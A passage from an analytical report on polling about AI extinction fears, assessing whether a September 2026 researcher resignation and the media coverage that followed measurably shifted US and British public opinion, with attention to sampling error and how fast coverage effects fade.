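The calculation also suggests that opinion would plateau. If the effects of coverage fade within weeks, a lasting increase in coverage moves opinion to a new level and keeps it there, much as Pew found from 2023 to 2026. But another lasting change, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, would produce the same pattern.

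### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day, although one person can account for several views. Within days, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios among the outlets that covered the warnings.

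The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison shows no rise in negativity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The March survey had about 1,400 respondents. If the later one did too, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points, and somewhat more after weighting, so a true rise of more than 2 or 3 points is unlikely.

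But the surveys were six months apart, so opinion could have improved over the summer and worsened again in September. The question was also a poor match for the news, because someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone may still expect it to be useful for planning meals.

In September, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Earlier polls asked about likelihood rather than concern. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of voters surveyed in May and June considered extinction from AI likely. Fear of extinction would appear to have risen by 20 points if the YouGov poll were used as the baseline, or by 46 if Jain's figure were used.

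The same problem affects opinion on the pace of development. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026). That is higher than the 59% in a Fox News poll in January (RealClearPolling) but lower than the 71% YouGov (2026) found in May. AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, so its result can't reflect the "Super Intelligence" order, which Trump signed on the 29th.

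YouGov did report growing worry in both the United States and Britain. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because people can come to see the risks as more serious without changing their minds about AI in daily life. In the experiments, too, articles most affected answers to the questions closest to their contents.

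Some of the reaction may also have faded before pollsters could measure it. AP-NORC interviewed people 16 to 20 days after the resignation. By then, about 5% of the first stories' effect would have remained at the fast rate in the calculation above, and a little under 40% at the slow rate. Continuing coverage would have renewed some of the effect.

The surge may have changed how important people consider AI more than how much they dislike it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, so that share had much room to rise. Repeating the question would show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority for voters, even if few changed their opinion of it.

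If it was still running in September, Jones's daily survey offers the best chance of measuring the reaction itself, because few people outside the company could have expected the resignation. But with a month of answers before and after it, the survey would reliably detect only a change of roughly 9 percentage points or more on a question that splits people evenly.
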